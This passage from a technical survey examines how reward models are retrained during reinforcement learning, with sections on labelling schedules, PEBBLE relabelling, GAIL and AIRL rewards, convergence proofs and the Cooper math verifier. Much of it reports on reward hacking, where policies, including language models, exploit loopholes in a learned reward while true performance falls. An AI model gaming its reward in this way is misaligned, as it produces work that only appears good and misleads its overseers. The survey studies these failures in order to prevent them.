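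Combining reward models took fewer resources than pooling labels and still kept old information. With 70 million parameters, the combinations did about as well as the newest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooled labels by the fourth round. Taking the lowest score is a form of the caution discussed earlier, since a low score from one model is enough to remove a response's advantage.

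Fresh labels repaired the reward model more easily than the policy. In runs where each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost variety, because a policy that rarely tries alternatives gives later training little to reinforce. With labels chosen the same way, runs improved every round if the policy restarted from the original model, although restarting discards useful learning along with the errors. Blending the original and latest policies brought steady improvement on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the worst runs still did badly.

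The average rewards also did not show all of the remaining error. The team compared the full distributions of learned and true scores and found that the mismatch shrank as the policy approached the behaviour in the labelled data, then grew again as the policy moved past it. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first.

Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a reward model that stays the same after a policy optimises it and people label the results. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach such a point only if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward cause small changes in behaviour. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

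### More data in each round

Engineers can also collect more data before each round of policy training. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) does this with labels that are easy to collect because they come from a game. The agent plays ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It plays each task many times, and the system records how often each action led to success. A process reward model learns to predict this figure, and the policy trains on the predictions. Both are language models with 3 billion parameters.

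With a reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts (recorded attempts at a task), the success rate began to fall after 400 steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the learned reward on validation data kept rising. Although Choudhury planned to compare this with a reward model trained on 70,000 rollouts, he describes a hacking curve only for the smaller set. The experiment therefore shows that 10,000 rollouts were too few for a long run, but not how much another 60,000 would have helped.

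A second experiment with 10,000 rollouts supports the same conclusion. The policy's success rate started at about 64%, fell to 32% and then recovered. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the learned reward. When he added guidance from an older policy, based on 70,000 of that policy's rollouts, training became steadier and success reached 82%. The extra data helped, but it also carried information about how another policy acted.

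Over three rounds of retraining, success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. Within each round, it climbed and then levelled off as the policy began to exploit the reward model outside its training data. Training a reward model on the new policy's rollouts let success rise again. The last gain was small, as in Wolf and colleagues' study, though Choudhury suspects the cause was a small model's limited capacity. His paper gives the number of rollouts per round as 10,000 in one place and 70,000 in another, so it is unclear how much data produced these gains.

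Unlike Wolf and colleagues' policies, Choudhury's policy continued successfully from round to round without a restart. Three differences could explain this: training stopped after 400 steps, about where the decline began in the hacking experiment; the labels recorded real success in the game; and both models were much larger than Wolf and colleagues'. No experiment has tested these explanations separately. The KL penalty's reference policy does not explain the difference, because Wolf and colleagues' continued runs, like Choudhury's, measured distance from the policy that began the round. Choudhury chose this reference because the reward model had learned from that policy's rollouts and was most reliable near them.

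### How often to relabel

Casper and colleagues warn that frequent reward model updates waste labels, while rare ones leave the policy training on unreliable rewards. Both problems follow from how an exploit spreads. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses an exploit, and the odds of using it double every 50 steps. At some point engineers draw 100 random pairs of responses from the policy and have people compare them. As before, only pairs in which exactly one response uses the exploit are informative.

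| Training step | Responses using the exploit | Informative pairs expected among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| 300 | 6% | 11 |
| 500 | 51% | 50 |
| 700 | 94% | 11 |
| 900 | 99.6% | 0.8 |

The labels collected at step 100 have only a slightly better than even chance of including an example of the exploit, and most of them repeat what the reward model already learned from similar behaviour. Step 300 is a good time to collect labels, because they include several examples of the exploit while the policy still produces mostly other responses. Labels collected at step 500 would be more informative, but half of the policy's responses would already be bad. By step 900, both responses in nearly every pair use the exploit.

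Having labellers compare each current response with one from an earlier policy extends this window, so nearly every pair at step 900 is informative. Pooling past labels also helps, because the reward model still trains on labels for responses that the policy no longer produces. Neither measure restores variety to a policy that has already collapsed.

The right interval also depends on how fast the policy moves, so it makes more sense to measure it in distance than in steps. Aouad and colleagues' law gives a rough guide, since each additional nat of useful movement requires about 2.7 times as many labels. At some point, it takes fewer labels to stop, label the policy's current behavior and start again from better data. The law doesn't give that point, because it covers only a single batch of labels.

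Published labelling schedules are based on judgement rather than on a comparison of labelling intervals. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, the labelling rate after $T$ steps was proportional to $1/(T+5\text{ million})$, so half the labels collected during a 50-million-step training run came in the first 12 million steps. Early labels reduce the risk of teaching the policy something it cannot unlearn, but under this schedule labels are scarcest late in training, when a skilled policy is most able to find loopholes in the reward model.

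Christiano and colleagues also trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. Wolf and colleagues found that all labels should be pooled, but their labels arrived in four equal batches, so the newest batch was still a quarter of the total. When labels arrive a few at a time, as in the Atari experiments, recent ones become a tiny share of the total unless the system drops old labels or gives new ones more weight.

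Researchers may not be able to choose the schedule freely when the labellers are human. In Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human labellers, labels arrived about every six hours, and the policy went through around 12 rounds of training in that time. A loophole could spread for that long before anyone could mark it down.

Ideally, engineers would relabel when the policy leaves the region where the reward model is reliable, but they cannot detect this from the learned reward, which rises either way. Disagreement among reward models is not a dependable sign either. Choudhury trained several on different parts of the data, and all their scores kept rising while the success rate fell. He considers detecting overoptimisation without measuring success itself an open problem. Engineers could test the reward model directly by labelling a small batch of the current policy's responses at regular intervals,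 but the labels used for this check would not go into training.

### The case for freezing or avoiding a learned reward

Engineers still have good reasons to freeze a reward model. A score of 0.8 from a frozen model means the same at the end of the run as at the beginning, so they can compare checkpoints, repeat the run, or try another algorithm on the same objective. When the reward model changes, the average score can rise because the policy has improved or because the reward model now gives higher scores to the same outputs. Gao and colleagues could predict the results of stronger optimisation because each of their reward models stayed fixed.

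Freezing the reward model also saves work. Each of Wolf and colleagues' four-round runs took about 35 hours on one high-end processor, even though their models were tiny by current standards. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Human labour is not always the larger expense, however. For a large language model, retraining and checking a reward model can take far more computing, though an expert also needs much longer to judge a long technical answer than to watch two short clips.

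DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further and avoided learned rewards for the reasoning part of its 2025 model DeepSeek-R1. Fixed rules checked whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. The company explained that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining one needs extra computing and complicates the process. The risk of reward hacking is a reason not to use a frozen reward model, and the extra computing and complexity are reasons not to use an updated one.

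The argument is strong where a rule can check the answer, as in mathematics problems with known solutions. It does not apply to tasks such as giving advice or writing a summary, and DeepSeek used reward models for general requests in a later stage of R1's training. Agents also exploit loopholes in rules, and there is no labeller who might notice. Someone has to find the loophole and rewrite the rule, which amounts to updating the reward by hand.

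A frozen reward model is therefore easiest to justify for short runs. A larger reward model or more initial labels delays the peak in true reward, and stopping before the peak avoids the decline. Cooper's frozen baseline, described later, still declined. To find the peak, engineers must measure the true reward as the policy changes, which for open-ended tasks requires people to judge the policy's latest responses. Freezing the reward model avoids retraining but still requires some labelling, and the reward model could learn from those labels too.

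## Instability from a reward that keeps changing

Correcting a reward model with new labels changes the reward, and the change itself can disrupt training. Suppose an update raises the reward for every step of a fixed-length task by 0.1. The old and new rewards rank all runs identically, so an agent could train well on either one alone. But if the reward changes halfway through training, the agent has to revise all its estimates of future reward, and its updates are unreliable until it has.

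Instability here means a loss of performance caused by changes in the reward, even when every version of the reward is reasonable. Reward hacking comes from errors within a version. Freezing the reward model can help distinguish the two. A policy that is hacking will usually exploit the frozen reward further, because no new labels can correct the errors. If the policy was only lagging behind the changes, it should recover once the reward stops changing. The training curves often differ too, since hacking raises the learned reward while the true reward falls, whereas both tend to fall in an unstable run.

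### Value estimates that lag behind

A critic's estimates of return go out of date when the reward changes. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra reward of 0.1 per step raises the correct estimate by $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$ in a long task. The critic approaches the correct estimate slowly because it usually learns from the next reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state, $r+\gamma V(s')$, which is also out of date. If every state gets one full update per pass, each pass removes only 1% of the remaining error, and halving the error takes about 69 passes.

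The old critic also distorts the policy update, which reinforces an action when $r+\gamma V(s')$ exceeds $V(s)$. Every action now looks 0.1 better than expected. This surplus cancels when averaged over all the actions the policy might take, but not in a small batch, so the update reinforces whatever the agent happened to try. The harm is greater if the critic updates some states before others. A state with a revised value can look up to 10 points better than an equally good state whose value is still old, and the policy moves toward it for that reason alone.

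Extra critic updates after each reward change shorten the lag. So does changing the reward more slowly, which the convergence proofs described below require.

### Old rewards in stored experience

A second kind of lag arises in off-policy algorithms, which store past steps in a replay buffer, along with the reward the model gave each one at the time, and train on them many times. Suppose an early reward model scored some behaviour at 0.9, fresh labels have since lowered the score to 0.2, and an alternative is worth 0.5. The critic learns roughly the average of the stored rewards, so it rates the bad behaviour above the alternative until the buffer holds more than four steps scored 0.2 for every three scored 0.9. The agent therefore has to repeat the bad behaviour many times before the critic reflects the correction already made to the reward model.

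On-policy algorithms avoid this by training on each batch once and then discarding it, so every reward comes from the current model. Christiano and colleagues used these algorithms in 2017, but they need more experience because the agent has to act again for every update. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead keeps past experience in a buffer and recalculates all of its rewards each time the reward model changes. In the example above, the reward for every copy of the bad behaviour drops to 0.2 at once.

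PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. It begins with 10,000 steps of practice without any task reward, because clips of a randomly twitching robot are hard for a judge to compare. During this phase the agent earns an intrinsic reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

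Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer. A state ten times as far from its $k$-th nearest neighbour earns 2.3 more reward, before the system rescales it. The agent spreads out over the states it can reach, and the first clips the judge sees are varied and fairly coherent.

After that, labelling and policy training alternate. In each round, the system favours pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50–50, fits three reward models to all the labels, relabels the buffer with the new rewards, and returns to training the policy. For a two-legged walker with a budget of 1,400 labels, the judge compared 140 pairs every 20,000 steps, so the reward changed ten times. A robot-arm task used 10,000 labels, collected 64 at a time, so the reward changed more than 150 times. Without relabelling, its buffer would have contained rewards from all of those versions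 of the reward model.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a simulated judge on three walking and running tasks and six robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. On the walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, their updated version of the 2017 method, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. On the robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward, though the hardest of these tasks had budgets of 25,000 or 50,000 labels.

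That comparison changes several things at once, so the team also added the components one at a time on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 labels. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly. Adding the reward-free practice then improved the speed of learning and the final score. The paper reports these gains only as learning curves over ten runs, without numbers. The relabelling result is still the most direct evidence in the study that outdated rewards do harm, because the versions with and without relabelling used the same number of labels and the same learning algorithm.

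Practice before the first label also helped Preference PPO on two of the three walking and running tasks, so part of PEBBLE's advantage is unrelated to the changing reward. In the later *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same practice phase and way of choosing pairs. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, with the largest margins on the robot arm tasks.

In a few further runs, each taking at most an hour of human time, the PEBBLE team judged the behavior themselves. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, while the 2017 work needed 900. The two-legged walker learned to use both legs from another 200 comparisons. When trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward, the same robot had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg.

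The amount of computing that relabelling requires, which Abdelkareem and colleagues objected to, grows with the size of the buffer and of the reward model. PEBBLE's reward models have only three layers of 256 units, so scoring a step with them takes very little computing. With a reward model as large as a modern language model, relabelling could account for most of the computing used in training. Relabelling also doesn't remove the first kind of lag. When it finishes, the rewards in the buffer are current, but the critic's estimates are still based on the old ones.

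### Drifting scale and tired networks

A reward model can change the strength of the reward without changing how it ranks clips. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on a pair of clips whose scores differ by 1 is 0.31 when the judge picks the higher-scoring clip. If the gap grows to 3, the loss falls to 0.05. So when the labels contain no contradictions, further training keeps widening the gaps between scores.

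A change in the scale of the reward affects any policy that weighs reward against something else. Soft actor-critic trains the policy to choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the expected return after the action and $\alpha$ is the weight on variety. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a difference of 0.1 in $Q$ between two actions, the policy picks the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. If the reward model triples all its scores, the ratio rises to 20. The agent then explores much less, even though the judges' preferences have not changed.

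Christiano and colleagues kept the scale of the rewards steady by normalising them to a fixed spread. PEBBLE passes each reward model's output through the tanh function, which confines it to between −1 and 1. But once all of a policy's behaviour is about equally good, normalisation stretches small and possibly meaningless differences to the same fixed spread. Tanh shrinks differences between scores near its limits, so raw scores of 3 and 4 become 0.995 and 0.999.

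A neural network may also adapt more slowly to a new target after fitting many earlier ones, an effect called loss of plasticity. One cause occurs in networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for all data receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot make it active again. Each large change of target can put more units in this state.

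The usual remedy for plasticity loss is to reinitialise some or all of a network's layers and let it relearn from stored data with the latest rewards, though performance drops temporarily. Ziegler and colleagues restarted their reward model at each retraining, and Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy in some runs. Neither team measured plasticity, so it remains uncertain how much its loss contributes to the instability of learned rewards.

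### When the reward is a discriminator

In adversarial imitation, the reward changes throughout training by design. The agent sees an expert's demonstrations but no labels. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its output becomes the agent's reward. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to learn new differences, which changes the reward. Some language-model systems train a critic against a generator in the same way.

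Let $D(s,a)$ be the probability that the discriminator gives to a state and action having come from the expert. The two best-known methods, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning, 2016) and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, 2017), turn it into a reward as follows:

$$r_{\text{GAIL}}=-\log(1-D)\qquad\qquad r_{\text{AIRL}}=\log D-\log(1-D)$$

If the expert produces a behaviour with frequency $p_E$ and the agent produces it with frequency $p_\pi$, the best possible discriminator outputs $D=p_E/(p_E+p_\pi)$. The AIRL reward is then $\log(p_E/p_\pi)$, which is positive when the agent produces the behaviour less often than the expert and negative when it produces it more often.

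| Expert's frequency relative to the agent's | $D$ | GAIL reward | AIRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| equal | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.10 |

An accurate discriminator can still produce a poor reward. Early in training, the agent behaves so unlike the expert that a discriminator can classify almost every example correctly. In the first two rows, one behaviour is ten times closer to the expert's than the other, but their GAIL rewards differ by only 0.0009, so the agent gets almost no guidance on how to improve. This is an extreme form of the low-variance problem that Razin and colleagues found in language models. The AIRL rewards for the same two rows differ by 2.3. However, a discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations may still rank the agent's failures in any order, because it is trained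 only to recognise them all as failures.

When the agent matches the expert exactly, which is the method's goal, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. Its classification accuracy is then 50%, and its reward is the same for all behaviour. Accuracy therefore does not measure reward quality, since the agent learns little from the reward when accuracy is near 100% and nothing when it is 50%. To give a useful reward, the discriminator has to stay between these extremes while the agent changes.

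In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to test which design choices help. They built over 50 choices into one configurable program, picked settings at random, and tested them on ten tasks. Five were simulated walking and running tasks, and the others used a robot hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept only every twentieth step.

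An overfitted or overly accurate discriminator can make the agent hard to train. In their experiments, techniques that restrain the discriminator helped on the harder tasks but made little or no difference on the four easiest. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard tools of supervised learning, worked nearly as well.

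Without regularization, the discriminator that supplies the reward did best with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's best rate of 0.0001 to 0.0003. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the low rate itself acts as a regularizer, and the discriminator's rate mattered much less with most of the other regularizers in place. Slow learning is thus one way to get a well-behaved reward, but it may not be needed when something else limits the discriminator. Giving the discriminator twice as many training batches even improved results slightly on the robot-hand tasks.

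Policies first trained to copy the expert's actions usually got worse as soon as reinforcement learning began, because the critic and the discriminator, which supplies the reward, still had random weights. On most tasks, this pretraining helped very little in the end.

Some apparent successes of adversarial imitation came mostly from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation. The GAIL reward is always positive, so an agent earns more by making an episode last longer. In tasks that end when the robot falls over, this alone teaches it to stay upright, even if the discriminator has learned nothing. The GAIL reward did much better than the alternatives on such tasks, but the advantage disappeared once the discriminator could also assign a reward to an explicit state marking the end of the episode.

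AIRL's reward also ranked best when the demonstrations came from another trained agent, but GAIL's ranked best when they came from humans. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward imposes an infinite penalty for visiting a state the expert never visits, while GAIL's penalty is always finite. The researchers suspect that the finite penalty helps when the agent cannot match a human exactly, for instance because the person paused to think. Only two of the ten tasks had human demonstrations, so this result may not carry over to other tasks.

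These experiments show what a tuned system can do, since the headline comparisons use the 95th percentile of performance across the random settings, roughly the best an engineer could expect from trying 13 of them. Other researchers have found the methods harder to use. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tuned a range of imitation methods automatically under equal conditions. They name the instability of adversarial training as a leading reason why GAIL is difficult to apply, and they mainly recommend considering methods without an adversary. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, left AIRL out of their main results table because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning.

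### How two sensible learners can spiral apart

A small game shows how training can fail although neither player makes a mistake. An agent chooses a number $x$, and the expert's choice is 0. The reward model sets a slope $y$, so that the agent earns $-xy$ and the expert earns 0. The agent changes $x$ to raise its own reward. The reward model changes $y$ to widen the expert's lead over the agent, which is $xy$. One player is therefore pushing the payoff $xy$ down while the other pushes it up. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

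$$x_{k+1}=x_k-0.1\,y_k\qquad\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+0.1\,x_k$$

The only resting point is $x=y=0$, where the agent copies the expert and the reward is flat. Squaring both equations and adding them gives

$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=1.01\,\big(x_k^2+y_k^2\big)$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. After 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$.

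Suppose the game starts at $x=1$ and $y=0$. At each step, the reward model responds sensibly to where the agent has just been, and it develops a slope that pushes the agent towards the expert. The agent reaches the expert after about 16 steps, but by then the slope is 1.08 and pushes the agent past. By step 32 the agent is at −1.17, further from the expert than at the start.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With steps of 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to turn through about the same angle, and the distance still grows by 5%. Slowing only one player doesn't help either, because with step sizes $a$ and $b$, each step multiplies the distance by about $\sqrt{1+ab}$ on average. If the players take turns, so that each reward model update uses the agent's latest move, they circle at a roughly constant distance and never settle.

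The agent has no best reply in this game, because against any positive slope its reward rises without limit as $x$ falls. Suppose the agent also receives a penalty of $cx^2/2$, which grows with the size of $x$. Each slope $y$ now has exactly one best reply, $x=-y/c$, and for small steps the spiral turns inward whenever the reward model's step size $b$ is smaller than $c$. With $c=0.05$ and a step size of 0.1 for the agent, the spiral widens by about 0.25% per step if the reward model's step size is also 0.1, and shrinks by about 0.2% per step if it is 0.01. Slowing the reward model helps here because the agent has a definite best reply to catch up with.

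Entropy regularisation, a bonus for varied actions, affects real policies somewhat like this penalty. If two actions have rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, the best policy without the bonus always takes the second, and raising the first reward by 0.02 makes it always take the first. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the same change lowers the probability of the second action from 52.5% to 47.5%. Small changes in the reward then cause small changes in the best policy, a condition that Wolf and colleagues noted reinforcement learning usually violates.

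### What convergence proofs require

Zeng and colleagues turned these ideas into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. They look for the reward parameters $\nu$ under which the best entropy-regularised policy, $\pi_\nu$, would be most likely to produce the expert's actions. The gradient of that likelihood is a difference between two averages:

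$$\nabla L(\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\nu r_\nu(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\nu}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\nu r_\nu(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

A step along this gradient raises the reward for what the expert does and lowers it for what the policy does. Older algorithms trained the policy to its optimum before each step, which is very slow for large problems. The new algorithm improves the policy once, collects one trajectory from the expert and one from the policy, and updates the reward. This saves a lot of computation, but the second average now comes from a policy that is not yet $\pi_\nu$, so the update may move the reward in the wrong direction.

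The proof keeps track of that gap. Let $e_k$ be the largest difference at step $k$ between the action values of the current policy and those of the best policy for the current reward. Then

$$e_k\le\gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L\,\lVert\nu_k-\nu_{k-1}\rVert$$

where $L$ limits how fast the best action values can change with the reward parameters. Each policy update shrinks the gap by the factor $\gamma$, and each reward update can widen it again. If the reward parameters never move by more than $\delta$ in one step, the gap settles at no more than $2L\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $200L\delta$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

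The algorithm therefore runs on two timescales, updating the reward more slowly than the policy. For a run of $K$ steps, the reward's step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. The average difference between the policy and its target and the average squared gradient of the likelihood then both fall at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. A small gradient means that the reward has nearly stopped changing, but it guarantees the best-fitting reward only when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

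On simulated robots with a single expert trajectory, the version of the method whose reward depends on both state and action had a much higher average score than GAIL over six runs.

| Task | GAIL | Single-loop method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,302 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

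The table does not show that separate timescales caused the difference in results, because the methods also optimise different objectives. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results from adversarial methods on the first four of these tasks, using more demonstrations and far more tuning.

The experiments also do not run the algorithm that the proof covers. The proof assumes exact action values for the current policy, while the program estimates them with a few steps of soft actor-critic. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes the requirement for exact values as intractable in practice and concludes that the earlier program has no guarantee.

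They prove convergence without exact values in two ways. The first runs one more value-learning step at each reward update than at the one before, so 1,000 reward updates need about 500,000 learning steps. The second uses a single learning step per reward update and relies on carefully separated step sizes. Its bound on the average policy gap falls only in proportion to $K^{-1/8}$, where $K$ is the number of steps, so halving the bound can take 256 times as many steps.

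Both proofs also need extremely wide networks. They cover two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns and, for the action values, the weights stay near their random starting point. Such a network behaves almost like a weighted sum of fixed features. Training cannot remove all of the error, and the remainder vanishes only as the width grows without limit. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used reward networks with two layers of 64 units. These did well, scoring 5,182 on the walker task against the expert's 5,344, but the theory does not explain why. The experiments did keep the two timescales apart, running ten episodes of policy training before each reward update.

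These proofs treat the demonstrations as fixed. When the reward model learns from labels on the policy's own behaviour, the reward also changes which data will arrive next. Chakraborty and colleagues include this effect through the extra gradient term introduced earlier. To compute it they need to know how the best policy parameters $\theta^*$ respond to a small change in the reward. At the optimum the policy's gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

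$$\nabla_\nu\theta^*=-\,\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta}V\big)^{-1}$$

where $V$ is the expected learned reward. The matrix to invert holds the second derivatives of $V$ with respect to every pair of policy parameters. For a policy with a million parameters it has a trillion entries.

Their algorithm takes several policy steps for each reward step, which again separates the timescales. They prove that the average squared gradient of the reward objective falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ reward updates. This rate is faster than the others partly because the proof assumes exact gradients and second derivatives, which a real agent has to estimate from a limited number of trajectories. As in the other proofs, a small gradient does not imply that the reward is correct.

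Large networks violate several of the remaining assumptions. The proof requires a unique best setting of the policy's parameters and an invertible matrix of second derivatives. A network of rectified linear units has neither, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Infinitely many settings therefore express the same policy. The curvature is zero along the directions that connect these settings, so the matrix has no inverse.

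The proof also assumes that the policy's gradient is small only near the best policy, which rules out getting stuck at a mediocre one. Researchers have shown this for policies with a separate parameter for each state and action, but it is not a safe assumption for deep networks. Zeng and colleagues also assume that the reward's gradient changes smoothly with its parameters, which isn't true of networks with rectified units because they have kinks. Finally, they assume that the agent can eventually reach every state from every other, which is false if, for example, a robot breaks something permanently.

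The theory is therefore more useful for choosing what to adjust than for guaranteeing a result. Summed over a whole run, Zeng and colleagues' inequality gives a bound on the average gap that depends on the total distance the reward moves, apart from a term for the initial gap. A hundred small updates are no worse on average than ten large ones that cover the same distance, and they avoid the sudden jumps that leave the critic's estimates far out of date. Engineers can therefore collect labels often, which correcting exploits requires, while limiting how far each update moves the reward. But removing an exploit may require a large change in the reward, and spreading that change over many updates means the policy is rewarded for the exploit for longer.

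## Where the correcting signal comes from

Frequent updates correct a reward model only if they add information that the model lacks. This information can come from an outside signal, which is evidence about quality that comes from neither the policy nor the reward model, such as a human label or an answer key. Repeated rounds of human labelling provide such a signal. Many recent methods for language models use no outside signal and train the reward model on labels built from the system's own judgements, which is much cheaper.

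The Bradley-Terry loss shows what the cheaper labels leave out. Suppose the reward model predicts that people prefer response A to response B with probability $\hat P$, and let the label $\mu$ be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. One training step changes the gap between the two scores in proportion to $\mu-\hat P$. If people actually prefer A with probability $P$, the average step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu]-\hat P=P-\hat P$$

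and the gap keeps moving until the prediction is right. If the system instead draws each label at random from the model's own prediction, $\mu$ averages $\hat P$ and the average step is zero. If it always marks the higher-scoring response as the winner, every step widens the existing gap. Say people prefer A 90% of the time but the model predicts 30%. Human labels push the gap towards A with an average strength of 0.6, while self-made labels push it towards B with a strength of 0.3.

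This argument treats each pair separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every pair. If the model ranks most pairs correctly, training on its own confident rankings may strengthen the features that made them correct, which can correct mistakes on other pairs. Self-made labels can therefore improve a reward model that is already mostly right, even though they contain no evidence about which of its confident rankings are wrong.

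An outside signal can be wrong too. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human comparisons of summaries, many of them while the policy was training, and the resulting policies mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. Labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written reference summaries. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers may have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, labellers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

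### A precise but incomplete answer checker

For mathematics problems, an outside signal is easy to get because a program can compare a final answer with an answer key. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used one such program, Math-Verify, to update a reward model at every step of policy training. They first tested the program on 1,098 answers, half of them correct.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
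|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 534 |

About 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers, because it often failed to recognise an answer in an unexpected format. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, accepted 99% of the correct answers, but only 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

If the checker supplied the reward directly, more than a third of correct answers would get no reward. Cooper instead uses the checker to pick one correct response per problem as a training example for the reward model, so the missed answers matter much less. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem. If eight are correct and the checker has an independent 37% chance of missing each one, it misses all eight only about once in 2,700 problems. In practice the misses would cluster, because one policy tends to format its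 answers the same way.

The 96% figure also depends on the share of the policy's answers that are correct. If only one answer in ten were correct and the checker's error rates stayed the same, about 72% of the accepted answers would be correct. The training examples would therefore be least reliable on the problems the policy most often gets wrong.

The reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and estimates the probability that a response is correct, given the problem and the reference answer. Hong and colleagues trained it on 58,700 responses from 11 language models, keeping only responses on which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B agreed. VerifyRM reached 89.4% accuracy on a benchmark of mathematics answers, compared with 79.9% for the checker. Ordinary reward models, which are not given the reference answer, scored about 50%.

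In each step of joint training, VerifyRM scores the policy's responses and the policy trains on those scores. Then the system picks a response that the checker accepts and has a language model rewrite it so that the reasoning ends in a wrong answer. If the checker accepts the rewrite, the language model tries again. VerifyRM trains to score the original above the rewrite. When the checker accepts none of the policy's responses to a problem, the system skips VerifyRM's update for that problem.

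Hong and colleagues trained two small policies for ten passes over 10,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward used for training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.57% | 38.50% |
| Checker alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.17% | 24.80% |
| VerifyRM with updates | 58.02% | 42.69% |

The paper reports an average of 38.91% for the Qwen policy trained with the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.17%. The policy therefore ended about 25 points below its starting level, rather than the 16 the paper describes. The decline began around step 120, when the frozen model's average reward jumped to nearly 1.0. When the reward model was updated during training, the average reward stayed around 0.5.

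VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy stayed near 89.7% as it was updated, varying by less than half a point, and the frozen version scored 89.4%. Despite this similarity, the policy succeeded with the updated version and collapsed with the frozen one. The benchmark measures off-policy accuracy, on other models' answers, so it would miss the responses that the collapsed policy learned to use to exploit its reward model.

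The updates prevented the collapse, but it is less clear how. Cooper makes every negative example by rewriting a correct solution to be wrong, so it does not train VerifyRM to give low scores to the policy's exploits. Comparing the two versions may make VerifyRM more sensitive to whether the final answer matches the reference, which would make many exploits fail. The checker's rejection is weak evidence that a rewrite is wrong, since 28% of the answers it rejected on the benchmark were correct. That share should be lower for the rewrites, because the language model's task was to make them wrong.

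The experiment gives strong evidence against freezing VerifyRM but only weak evidence for preferring the updated version to the checker, which it beat by about half a point on each policy. The experiment also had no comparison run that updated the reward model equally often without the checker, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit came from the answer key and how much from a changing reward being harder to exploit.

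### Step rewards, verifiers and critics

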